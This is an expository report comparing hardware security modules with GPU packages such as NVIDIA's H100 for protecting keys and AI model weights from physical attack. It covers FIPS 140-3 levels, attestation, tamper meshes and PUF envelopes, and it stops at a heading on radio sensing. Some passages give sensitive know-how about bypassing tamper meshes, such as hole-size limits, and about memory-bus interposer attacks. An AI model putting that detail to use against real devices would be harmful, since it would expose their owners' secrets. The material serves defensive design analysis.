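# Tamper-responding hardware security modules and GPU packages: how each withstands physical attack

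## What the two devices hold and who attacks them

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them inside a protected boundary. Banks, certificate authorities and governments have relied on HSMs for decades, and the strongest of them erase their keys when someone tries to break in. An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. Companies often run their AI models on accelerators in buildings that belong to somebody else, and chip makers have added features to keep the building's owner from reading what the accelerator computes. Both kinds of device hold secrets for someone who is not present, but they differ enormously in how much they hold and in what their makers assume about the people with physical access to them.

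### Keys in an HSM

A certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, uses an HSM to protect its private key, which is a long secret number. The authority signs each site's certificate with this key, and web browsers check the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who copied the private key could sign a false certificate for a bank's website, and browsers would accept it. To sign a certificate, staff send it to the HSM, which computes the signature and returns only that. Banks similarly use HSMs to compute PINs and the verification codes on payment cards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, defines an HSM as a device that guards keys and does cryptography with them.

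An HSM can hold very little secret data. IBM introduced the 4758, an HSM in the form of a plug-in card, in August 1997. The following year it became the first device to pass Level 4, the top level of the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (then FIPS 140-1, now FIPS 140-3). The security policy for the card's second version (IBM, 2000) describes a small but complete computer with a 99 MHz processor, encryption circuits and program storage, all inside a membrane that detects penetration. The card keeps its secrets in 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory. They include the private key it uses to prove its identity and secrets belonging to the customer's software.

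### Weights in a GPU package

A GPU package is the sealed component that most people would call "the chip", although it contains several chips. The GPU die, a single piece of silicon, does the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, and a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring, connects the die to the memory. The package usually has a metal lid or stiffening frame, and a cooler presses down on top. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the H100 as a package of this sort, with GPU and HBM together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines a server with eight H100s, each with 80 GB of memory, or 640 GB in all.

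Much of the data in that memory is worth stealing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the model's weights, users' prompts, the text the model generates, activations (intermediate results), and the KV cache, which stores what the model has already computed about a conversation. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere. An H100 has about two and a half million times as much memory as the 4758 reserves for secrets.

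The two devices also differ in how they use what they hold. An HSM uses a key briefly and can keep it in a small dedicated memory. A GPU rereads the weights at very high speed for each piece of output the model produces, and its processors need them unencrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both the H100's generation of chips (Hopper) and the next (Blackwell) hold the weights unencrypted in HBM, because encrypting every memory access would slow the GPU too much; the hardware controls which code may read them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but reports that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its HBM, though the paper's authors could not rent a B100 in the protected configuration. The claim that weights sit unencrypted in HBM is therefore safest for the H100.

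The GPU holds a few secrets that resemble an HSM's. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100 and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy during manufacture. The GPU also holds temporary session keys, which disappear when it resets.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Product literature often uses "tamper-proof" for three quite different kinds of protection.

Tamper resistance makes an attack slow or difficult. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999), a set of slides from IBM's research laboratory, lists weight, material and chip coatings among the means. A typical example is a hard coating that clings to the circuit, so scraping it off is likely to ruin the chip. The coating slows an attacker but gives no warning that an attack is under way.

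Tamper evidence shows an inspector that somebody has opened the device. Seals and special tapes are common examples, and slides from the design firm Grand Idea Studio also list "bleeding paint", which releases a contrasting color when scratched. These marks help only if someone checks for them. They help the owner of a key far more than the owner of a model, because a certificate authority that finds a broken seal can revoke the key and issue another, while nobody can revoke a copied set of weights.

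A tamper-response circuit detects an intrusion while it happens and acts, usually by erasing secrets. Some earlier mechanical cipher machines cleared their key settings when someone opened the case. In the 4758, an always-on circuit monitors the membrane and shorts out the memory that holds the secrets if it detects penetration. Of the three protections, only tamper response still helps against an attacker with plenty of time and no fear of discovery, provided that its sensors detect the attack.

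### Confidential computing and attestation

In an ordinary cloud, a customer's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor, and anyone who controls it, can read everything in the virtual machine. Confidential computing prevents this by running the workload in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts by the hypervisor to swap, replay or remap that memory. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can shut it down at any moment, so SEV-SNP protects secrecy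 and integrity but not availability.

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it runs. It is the only way a remote customer can know that the protections are on. For the H100, Nertney describes an exchange that begins with a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, so that an attacker cannot pass off an old report as new. The GPU returns that number with measurements, which are digests of its firmware and configuration, and signs them all with a key that traces back to the identity key in its fuses. A verifier then checks the signature and certificates, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that model and driver. A valid report establishes which code is running, but that code may still have bugs. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing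 Consortium, the industry body that maintains the definition, does not count a protected virtual machine as confidential computing if nobody attests it.

A GPU joined to a protected virtual machine needs both encryption and attestation, because it starts outside the virtual machine's boundary. Data on its way to the GPU passes through ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read, and then over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the cards in a server. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore agree on a session key and encrypt the traffic. The virtual machine also needs attestation to check that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is up to date. Otherwise, the device could be a fake, or a real H100 running outdated firmware, and the virtual machine would be encrypting its weights for the attacker. In NVIDIA's Blackwell design, the GPU releases its session keys only after the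 chain of attestation checks out. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, likewise recommends tying decryption of sensitive data to attestation.

### Three attackers

In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, Weingart describes physical attacks ranging from simple ones that need little skill to complex ones that need trained people and considerable resources. Three kinds of attacker, who differ in access and tools, cover most of that range.

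The technician has legitimate but brief access and ordinary tools. This attacker can plug a device into a free port, pull out a memory module or a GPU and put it back, and log in to the server's management controller. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker of an H100 can do all of this except remove a memory module, and can also load different firmware or reassign a GPU to another customer's virtual machine. Anderson and Kuhn point out in *Tamper Resistance - a Cautionary Note* that a service engineer could disable the tamper protection of the VISA security module, an HSM for banks, on one visit and extract the keys on the next. This did not worry banks much because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits.

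The intruder has hours alone with a running machine and a bus interposer, a device inserted into a memory or PCIe connection to record or alter its signals. (It is unrelated to the silicon interposer inside a GPU package.) Nertney notes that engineers routinely use PCIe analyzers of this kind to debug new chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that place an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records encrypted memory traffic and works out secrets from it, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to one physical location and exploits the overlap. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail is cheap and takes about three minutes, but it also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The company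 that runs the server already has that control, so the requirement is a smaller obstacle for it than for an intruder.

Designers disagree about whether to defend against an intruder with physical access to the buses. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists bus monitoring among the basic physical attacks that are in scope. NVIDIA aimed to prevent interposers on PCIe and memory buses from leaking any data. However, an H100 depends on technologies such as SEV-SNP to protect data in the server's main memory, and according to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP does not defend against memory-bus interposition. NVIDIA's goal for the memory bus therefore depends partly on processors that are not guaranteed to meet it.

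The laboratory owns the device, or can keep it as long as it likes, and can open chip packages. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists ion-beam milling, which cuts away material at microscopic scale, and electro-optical probing, which uses light to observe a working circuit, as ways to read out logic and memory. Weingart's slides add water jets, lasers, chemicals and shaped explosive charges. A laboratory can also buy spare units and ruin them for practice. Anderson and Kuhn worried most about opponents with unsupervised access to many copies of the same device.

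An accelerator is still hard for such a laboratory to attack. Gu and colleagues judge that probing the connections or the HBM inside a modern GPU package carries a high chance of destroying the silicon, and they leave it out of scope. Weights and prompts are harder still to extract because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the laboratory would probably have to open the package while it was running and still needed its cooler. The identity key is easier to attack because the fuses that hold it keep their contents without power, so the laboratory can work on a cold chip.

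### The holder as attacker

The strongest HSMs are designed on the premise that the holder may be the attacker. IBM's security policy for the 4758 describes a computation at a remote site, under the physical control of a party who may benefit from tampering with it. IBM wanted a card that needed no trusted couriers or on-site security officer, so its tamper protection runs from the moment it leaves the factory. Not every HSM is built this way. IBM sold a version of the same card with weaker tamper detection, and the VISA module was acceptable largely because the room around it was secured.

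Confidential computing has a more complicated threat model. Asad and colleagues observe that the company that runs the hypervisor in a cloud typically also owns the building. SEV-SNP treats that company's software as hostile but relies on the company not to attack the machine physically. The consortium's 2022 paper includes anyone with physical access to the hardware among the people a TEE should keep out, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as scraping chips and probing them with electron microscopes. Its stated aim is to make an attack by the owner economically unattractive, though it notes that nation states and some academic institutions weigh the costs differently. The consortium's 2026 paper explicitly states that confidential computing depends on the physical security of the data center.

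Buyers can easily miss this limit. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the consortium's own papers contradict. A cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards may be content with the weaker protection. IBM had a harder case in mind, in which whoever holds the machine has both the motive and the time to open it. The remaining question is whether anyone has built an accelerator for that case.

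## What the four FIPS 140-3 levels require

FIPS 140-3 sets four security levels for anything that does cryptography inside a defined boundary, from a software library to a bank's HSM. Level 4, the highest, is the closest thing buyers have to a public test for a device whose holder may attack it. IBM's 4758 reached Level 4 in 1998. Since July 2026 the standard has also covered an AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, which is certified at Level 2, so the physical requirements allow a fairly direct comparison between HSMs and GPUs. Those requirements were written to protect cryptographic keys, though, which matters a great deal to an owner of model weights.

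### The standard and its tests

The US standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is short and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. NIST amends both in a series of its own publications, one of which lists the approved cryptographic functions. The requirements cover eleven areas, including physical security, operator logins, self-tests and key handling.

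The four levels date from the first version of the standard, in 1994. A working group from government and industry wanted buyers to match the cost of protection to their data, which ranged from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives. The group also considered settings from guarded facilities to completely unprotected locations. US federal agencies must follow the standard when they use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information, and private buyers may adopt it. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the standard's validation scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP).

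A manufacturer that wants a certificate hires an independent, accredited laboratory. ISO/IEC 24759 splits the requirements into hundreds of assertions, each with a list of what the manufacturer must document and what the tester must do. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's amendments to those lists. Under these amendments, the tester's report must describe the method, tools and results, not just answer yes or no. To check a hard coating, the tester verifies its hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures the module will meet in operation, storage and shipping. To check erasure, the tester notes which keys are in the module, gives the erase command and then tries to use each key. A manufacturer that relies on argument bears the burden of proof.

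The laboratory then sends its report to the CMVP. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, review begins only after the laboratory has paid a fee and the program has staff available. The laboratory does conformance testing, which means it checks the module against a fixed list and has no open-ended budget to break it any way it can.

*High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, gives the number of physical security assertions as 18 at Level 1, 32 at Level 2, 62 at Level 3 and 76 at Level 4. The total across all areas rises from 238 at Level 1 to 353 at Level 4, so physical security accounts for about half of the increase.

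### Physical protection at each level

Level 1 asks only for production-grade parts with the standard protective layer that chip makers apply. An ordinary commercial chip qualifies.

Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build certified products around one of AMD's chips, the covering must hide critical details of how the module works. A typical Level 2 module is a metal box with a seal across the joint. The opacity rule applies to visible light, but laboratories often examine chips in infrared, which passes through silicon. Seals do little against someone who has the device and doesn't plan to return it.

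Level 3 requires a strong or hard enclosure. If the enclosure has a removable cover or a door, the module must detect its opening and immediately erase (zeroize) all unprotected sensitive security parameters (SSPs), the standard's term for keys, passwords and related data. Ventilation slots and other openings must keep out probes. Tamper-evident seals must carry unique numbers so that an attacker cannot replace a broken seal with an identical one. A module with a switch under its lid can meet the response requirement even if it cannot detect someone drilling through its side.

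Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure, usually with a tamper mesh, a layer of fine conductors that triggers an alarm when cut or shorted. The module must also resist fault induction, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage spike or a laser pulse, so that it makes an error that reveals a key. Level 4 also adds requirements unrelated to the enclosure, such as multi-factor login for operators and, according to atsec, a full erasure that returns the module to its factory state.

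An attacker may also change the conditions around the module without touching its enclosure. Very cold memory loses its data more slowly, and a chip running on too little voltage can make mistakes that weaken its security. Environmental failure protection (EFP) is circuitry that continuously measures temperature and voltage. When either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately zeroize its unprotected SSPs. Environmental failure testing (EFT) is a laboratory procedure that needs no such circuitry. In Schaffer's version for temperature, the tester cools the module until it shuts down or erases its secrets, and also heats it from a normal temperature until it does the same. A module also passes if it keeps working normally across the test range. Manufacturers can choose between EFP and EFT at Level 3, but Level 4 requires EFP.

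A module can meet the EFP requirement by shutting down, without erasing anything. An HSM with battery-backed memory could therefore switch off with its keys intact and rely on its envelope to protect them. Shutting down a GPU would come closer to erasure, because HBM soon loses its data without power, although cold would delay the loss.

### Chip, card or server

The physical requirements also depend on the module's form, called its embodiment. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit. A multi-chip embedded module is a group of connected chips inside a larger product whose case need not protect them. A multi-chip standalone module has several chips in its own protected enclosure, as a network encryptor does. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists IBM's 4770, a PCIe card descended from the 4758, as multi-chip embedded. An accelerator card would be too, while a sealed server with eight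 GPUs would be a multi-chip standalone module.

The GPU package is harder to classify as single-chip or multi-chip, because buyers handle it as one component although it contains several chips. The classification would matter at Level 4, where a single chip can qualify with a hard, clinging coating but a module of several chips needs an envelope that detects intrusion.

A chip maker can supply only part of the protection. AMD offers a circuit for its chip that monitors the debugging port, can erase a battery-backed key and accepts alarm signals from elsewhere in the product. AMD leaves the coatings and the enclosure to the company that builds the product. NVIDIA and a server builder would have to divide the work in much the same way.

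A certified boundary can also be far smaller than the product around it. NIST lists hardware certificates from Micron and KIOXIA for "sub-chip" modules, security blocks inside a larger chip. Each certificate comes with a public security policy, where an owner of model weights can check whether the HBM lies inside the boundary. Corsec worked with NVIDIA on the H100's validation, and its *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports Level 2, which requires no response to an intrusion.

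### What the module must erase

Levels 3 and 4 require the erasure of unprotected sensitive security parameters (SSPs), and a model's weights are almost certainly not SSPs. SSPs include public parameters, such as public keys, which need protection only from alteration, and critical parameters, which must also stay secret. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of ISO/IEC 19790, defines a critical security parameter as security-related information whose exposure, alteration or misuse can compromise the security of the module. Its examples are secret and private keys, passwords and PINs. It defines a compromise as the exposure or misuse of a critical parameter, tampering with a public one, or damage to the module's integrity or availability.

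By these definitions, a module is still secure if a thief copies a model's weights out of HBM but leaves the keys alone, even though the owner's model has been stolen. The definitions don't protect users' prompts or the KV cache either.

A manufacturer could therefore seal an accelerator to Level 4, have it erase only its keys when a sensor trips, and still meet the requirement while leaving gigabytes of unencrypted weights in memory. If the owner has encrypted the weights stored on disk, destroying the key makes them useless, and Schaffer confirms that a module need not erase SSPs that are themselves encrypted. But the working copy on an H100 has to be unencrypted, so destroying the key does not protect it.

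A buyer who wants that copy erased has to request it separately and set a time limit. The NIST text requires erasure to finish before an attacker could compromise the SSPs, but gives no number of seconds. That requirement is easy to meet for the 4758's 32 kilobytes of secrets and much harder for a server with 640 gigabytes of HBM.

A manufacturer can do more than the standard requires. It could, for instance, cut power to the HBM on every alarm and describe that in its security policy. But the buyer would be relying on the manufacturer's own design, and the level on the certificate would not be evidence that the extra protection works.

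### One number for eleven areas

Vendors advertise a module's overall level, which is the lowest it achieved in any applicable area, so the overall level can understate physical security. NIST's *Certificate #3886* (2021), for Utimaco's CryptoServer CSe, lists Level 3 overall but Level 4 for physical security. Apple includes both levels in the names of some of its entries on NIST's list, which end in "SL2/PHY3" for Level 2 overall and Level 3 physical. Likewise, the H100 is Level 2 overall, so its physical security is at least Level 2 and may be higher.

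The physical security rating is the first one to check when an accelerator must keep intruders out. A device rated Level 4 for physical security but Level 3 overall may resist a drill as well as one rated Level 4 throughout. It may have missed Level 4 overall because it lacks multi-factor login or the more heavily annotated design documents that Level 4 requires.

A certificate also applies only to specific versions of a product. The certificate for IBM's 4770 covers ten hardware part numbers and two firmware releases, and applies only when the operator runs the card in its FIPS mode. IBM had to have it updated in March 2025, nineteen months after the first validation. GPU makers often revise their firmware, so they would have to update their certificates repeatedly or have customers run code that the laboratory never examined.

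NIST warns that conformance is not sufficient to make a module secure. The operator remains responsible for judging whether the protection is adequate and for accepting the remaining risk. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* claims that the company's new Level 4 design "makes physical security irrelevant", which goes well beyond what laboratories test for. Level 4 requires the module to detect and respond to penetration, but the remaining risk includes attacks that the sensors miss.

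### Levels and attack points

NIST describes the goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, but its levels are qualitative and don't include attack costs. Level 4 is harder to defeat than Level 3, but the standard does not specify how long defeating it takes or what equipment an attacker would need. An owner who knows roughly what the weights are worth therefore has no attack cost to compare that value with.

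Other schemes try to measure the attacker's effort. Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, including smart cards. Its evaluators score the most practical attack they can find on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, device access and equipment it requires. The total is the attack potential. An attack that any technician can finish in an afternoon with a screwdriver scores close to zero, and one that takes specialists several months with custom-built tools scores high. The payment-card industry scores attacks on PIN terminals and HSMs in a similar way, and a device can pass only if the attack reaches a minimum total.

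IBM's 4770 has a Level 4 certificate. Kisley (2023), in *PCI-HSM v4.0 certification for CEX8S/4770 on IBM Z16*, reports that the payment-card industry's standards council also approved the card, with IBM's banking firmware, as a device for handling PINs.

A score is a better measure than a level of how hard the device is to break, but evaluators have to estimate the points, and they can score only the attacks they know about. A score can also become outdated quickly as tools get cheaper. Tapping a modern memory bus had seemed to need expensive laboratory equipment until TEE.fail and Battering RAM showed that it could be done with cheap memory interposers.

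Points for limited access reflect the guards, the locks and the few minutes an intruder has alone with the machine. An attacker who holds the accelerator has unlimited access, so those points should drop to zero. The same device would score lower in a customer's basement than in a bank's computer room, although its FIPS level would be the same in both.

Neither system gives a price in dollars. The points would still be more useful for accelerators, because an owner could at least require a minimum total, calculated assuming the attacker owns the machine.

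### Certificates after September 2026

FIPS 140-3 has been slow to replace FIPS 140-2. NIST began validating modules under the new standard in September 2020 and stopped taking most new submissions under the old one in April 2022. According to an archived NIST notice, the final step was to move modules certified under FIPS 140-2 to a historical list after 21 September 2026, after which agencies could keep using them only in existing systems. On historical certificates, NIST tells federal agencies not to include the module in new procurements and leaves continued use to each agency's own assessment of the risk.

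The 22 September change is administrative and did not make sealed cards easier to open. It does affect which Level 4 hardware an agency can buy, because the best-known examples achieved that level under the old standard.

IBM's 4767, 4769 and 4770 cards all reached Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the older 4767, had already moved to the historical list. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists 21 September 2026 as the expiry date for the 4769, and NIST's certificate for the 4770 has the same date. No replacement certificate for the 4770 appears among the modules that NIST validated between September 2024 and mid-November 2026, though two hardware entries from that period have no vendor or product name, and one of them could be the replacement.

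Utimaco presents its u.trust CSe-Series as the successor to the CryptoServer CSe, and its undated article on Level 4 describes the new series' FIPS 140-3 validation as "currently in progress". Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* reports that the less heavily protected Se-Series has reached Level 3. Other mainstream HSMs have also reached Level 3, including the Luna T-Series that Thales sells to the US government, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*.

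A full list of Level 4 holders is hard to compile because NIST's list of active certificates doesn't show each module's level, which appears only on the individual certificates. In mid-November 2026 the list had 754 entries, each giving the module's vendor, name, type and date. NIST validated one of these modules, the ENFORCER R2 from the sealed-server company Private Machines, on 9 November. IBM and Utimaco are the makers best known for Level 4 hardware, but on the public record IBM's Level 4 rating was under the old standard and Utimaco's was still pending.

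In February 2025, ISO/IEC published a third edition of 19790, the international standard underlying FIPS 140-3, and a matching edition of the test standard, 24759. The new edition of 19790 cancels the 2012 edition. FIPS 140-3 is ambiguous about which editions apply. It names the 2012 and 2017 editions, but it also states that the latest edition applies wherever it refers to either document. Schaffer's test requirements specify the older editions, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, last updated in April 2026, still directs manufacturers to them. The new edition of 19790 rewords and rearranges the requirements and adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. It keeps the four levels, the embodiments, EFP and EFT.

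## How a sealed module senses an intrusion

Most modules that detect intrusion from every side, as Level 4 requires, use a tamper mesh and a battery-powered internal circuit that constantly checks the mesh. IBM's recent cards work this way. A mesh suits a plug-in card far better than a server, which is a problem for anyone who wants to seal accelerators. Researchers have proposed three designs that either replace the mesh or make it easier to build, and one of them, radio sensing, has been tested in a working server.

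### How small a hole the mesh can detect

In a simple mesh, one long conductor runs back and forth across a flexible sheet, which the maker folds around the circuit board. If the track is w wide and the gap between neighboring runs is s wide, a tool thinner than s can pass through a gap without touching the conductor. A thicker tool may also get through, because shaving the edge of a track does not break it. An intruder has the most room in the middle of a gap, where the hole cuts equally into the tracks on both sides and breaks them only when it reaches their far edges. The largest hole that leaves the conductor in one piece is therefore just under s + 2w wide.

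If tracks and gaps are both 0.1 mm wide, the limit is 0.3 mm, which is enough room for a probe. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues imitated probing attacks with medical needles as thin as 0.1 mm, and they note that shops sell wire thinner than 0.05 mm.

If a second layer with the same dimensions has its tracks directly over the gaps in the first, any hole of 0.2 mm or more breaks a track in at least one layer. Crossing the two layers at right angles leaves the limit at 0.3 mm, because the intruder can make the hole where gaps in the two layers cross. The maker can also lay two separate conductors side by side at different voltages, so that a metal tool touching both causes a short. This lowers the limit for metal tools to s + w, or 0.2 mm, but doesn't help against a laser.

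Finer tracks reduce the limit further but require a longer conductor, whose length is the area of the boundary divided by s + w. Covering both faces of a 20 by 10 cm card at the spacing above takes 200 meters of track. The server that Staat and colleagues used in their tests measures 45 by 76 by 9 cm and would need about 4.5 kilometers. A crack anywhere in the track has the same effect on the circuit as an intrusion, so the module would erase its keys even though no attack had occurred.

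Staat and colleagues write that manufacturing IBM's modules takes many intricate steps and intensive quality control. They expect aging and environmental changes to cause reliability problems when a designer extends tamper detection to a whole server case. A technician also could not replace a failed fan or memory module inside a mesh, because nobody can open a mesh and seal it again. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a workshop report, a larger chip can be harder to attack, but attacks on it can also be harder to detect.

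### What the circuit measures

The simplest check is continuity. The circuit sends a current through the track and raises an alarm if the current stops arriving or appears in a neighboring conductor. Microchip's *Anti-tamper Mesh* describes a miniature version inside a chip, where an active mesh covers the system controller and the cryptographic processor and detects cut or shorted wires. A continuity check cannot detect an intruder who keeps the current flowing by adding their own wire.

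Resistance is a better measure, because a detour usually changes it. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the first generation of enclosures as meshes that monitor this property continuously. A designer can make small changes easier to detect by dividing the mesh into four segments of equal resistance and connecting them as a bridge, a standard measuring circuit. Each pair of segments divides the supply voltage V in half, and the circuit compares the two halves:

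V_out = V × [R2/(R1 + R2) − R4/(R3 + R4)]

The output is zero while the segments' resistances match. If the resistance of one segment changes by a small fraction x, the output is about V·x/4, where V is the supply voltage, so a 1% change with a 3-volt supply produces about 7.5 millivolts. Warming the whole mesh raises all four resistances together and leaves the output close to zero, which prevents many false alarms.

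Even a bridge can fail to detect a small hole. In the 200-meter mesh, each segment is 50 meters long. A hole that halves the track's width for 0.1 mm adds as much resistance as another 0.1 mm of track, which raises the segment's resistance by one part in 500,000. An alarm set at 1% would react only when an intruder had bypassed about half a meter of track. On the server-size mesh, the intruder would have to bypass 11 meters to trigger the same alarm. Dividing the mesh into many more segments restores sensitivity but adds wiring and places for a fault.

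Capacitance, the amount of charge that two neighboring conductors hold at a given voltage, depends on their shape, their spacing and the material between them. A hole can therefore change the capacitance without breaking either conductor. Temperature and moisture also change it, so the circuit needs a wider tolerance or a way to correct for them.

After fitting the mesh, the maker usually pours resin around it, a step called potting. Like a chip coating that clings to the chip, the resin sticks to the mesh, so scraping it off is likely to tear the tracks.

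### Two versions of one IBM card

IBM sold the 4758 with two kinds of sensor, so it is a good example of how much the mesh adds. The Model 2 had the full membrane and was designed for Level 4. For the Model 23, IBM replaced the conductive mesh with a contact under the cover as the main trigger and aimed for Level 3 (IBM, 2000). The two models had nearly identical processors, software and circuits for receiving the sensor's signal. IBM had paired an earlier Level 4 card, the Model 1, with a cheaper version in the same way.

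Lifting the cover triggers the sensor in either card, but the Model 23's sensor, like most lid switches, can miss a drill through the side. IBM says only that "many" penetrations trigger the contact. In the Model 23's security policy, IBM claimed Level 4 in every other applicable area, including key management and self-tests, so the sensor alone lowered the overall rating.

Lid switches remain common at Level 3. Staat and colleagues cite the HSM behind Amazon's key management service, a hard metal box with a removable cover and an internal switch that erases the keys when the cover is opened. A similar switch would be cheap to fit to an accelerator server but would miss the same attacks.

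### The battery and the alarm circuit

A mesh can detect an intrusion only while it has power. Without a safeguard against power loss, an intruder could unplug the module, open it at leisure and look for the keys in its memory. In their conference talk *Can’t touch this*, Götte and Scheuermann distinguish an HSM from a smart card partly because the HSM is always on and destroys its contents when the power fails.

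The tamper circuit has to work during shipping and storage too, so its battery has to outlast the slowest delivery. The 4769's battery sits on its own small card next to the main one. In the 4769's security policy, IBM (2023) tells operators to check for a low-battery warning as often as possible and replace the battery as soon as possible, because the 4769 treats a battery below 2.4 volts as an attack. It then erases its secrets and never starts again.

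Only the tamper hardware in the IBM 4769 can trigger this kind of erasure. The card's firmware plays no part in it, so a firmware bug cannot stop it. The 4769 and 4770 also accept a warning signal from an external sensor, and a server builder could use this input for a switch on the chassis. However, the customer's application decides how to respond to that signal, which makes it a much weaker safeguard than the envelope.

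### Temperature, voltage and radiation

The security policy for the 4770 (IBM, 2023) describes two responses for the environmental failure protection (EFP) that Level 4 requires. Under moderately abnormal conditions, the card holds itself in reset and keeps its secrets until conditions return to normal. Under extreme conditions, it erases its secrets and becomes permanently unusable. The 4769 has the same limits.

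| Condition | Card holds itself in reset | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
| Heat | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | 5 V supply below 4.76 V | battery below 2.4 V |
| High voltage | 5 V supply above 5.89 V | 5 V supply above 6.28 V, or 3.3 V supply or battery above 4.2 V |

The card also erases its secrets if the temperature changes too fast. The upper temperature limits for reset and erasure are close together. Each has a tolerance of 2 °C, so a card that resets at 85 °C might erase its secrets at 88 °C. This small gap is workable for IBM because a card held in reset presumably produces little heat. A sealed accelerator would produce far more heat, and a cooling failure could look much like an attack.

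IBM's hardness test of the 4770's enclosure covers −42 °C and 93 °C. Allowing for tolerances, the module erases its secrets by the time it reaches −41 °C or 92 °C. An intruder therefore cannot make the enclosure brittle or soft by cooling or heating it beyond the tested range without first triggering the erasure.

A strong dose of ionizing radiation can imprint data in some kinds of memory so that it survives erasure. A sensor can detect the radiation and trigger the erasure early. IBM lists temperature and voltage alarm limits for the 4769 and 4770 but none for radiation. Some makers of sealed devices also fit vibration sensors and light sensors, since light should never reach the inside of an intact module.

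### Covers that hold the key

The mesh's battery limits the module's life, and the owner loses the keys if the battery dies. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can avoid the need for a battery. It derives a secret from random manufacturing variation in a physical object, so the secret need not be in any memory when the power is off.

Vincent Immler and colleagues applied the idea to a mesh in 2018 with B-TREPID, a batteryless tamper-resistant envelope with a PUF and integrity detection. The capacitances between the conductors differ slightly from one envelope to the next. When the module starts, a circuit measures these differences and computes a key from them. According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, the module uses this key to decrypt its other keys. If a drill damages the envelope, even while the power is off, the capacitances change. The next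 time the module starts, the circuit computes the wrong key and the stored secrets stay encrypted.

The key has to survive ordinary changes in temperature but be destroyed when someone drills into the module, a conflict the 2022 paper calls a dilemma. To tolerate temperature changes, the module has to correct a few wrong measurements, and this also corrects some of the errors caused by an attack.

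Suppose, for example, that the envelope provides 128 measured values of 2 bits each, and the module can correct 5 wrong ones. A hole that spoils 3 values leaves the key intact, and the module starts normally. A hole that spoils 20 values stops the module from starting, but an intruder who measured the other 108 would have to guess only 15 correctly, because the module's error correction would fix the other 5. That leaves 4 to the 15th power, or about a billion, combinations, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. To be safe, even a small hole would have to spoil many more than 20 values. This is presumably why B-TREPID checks the integrity of the conductors as well as computing the key.

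The wiretap channel in the 2022 paper's title is a model from communications theory in which an eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of a message than the intended recipient. Here the intruder is the eavesdropper and the drill adds the noise. The designer must choose a code that works for the undamaged envelope and fails for the damaged one. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) continues the theoretical work on this kind of protection.

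A PUF envelope mainly protects a module that is switched off. Once the module is running, its keys are in working memory, so a circuit has to monitor the envelope in the usual way. An accelerator would benefit less, because its HBM holds no weights while the power is off. A PUF could still protect the accelerator's identity key and the key to the weights on disk during shipping and storage. Staat and colleagues call PUF covers promising but judge them hard to extend from a circuit board to a complete system.

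### Radio waves inside the case

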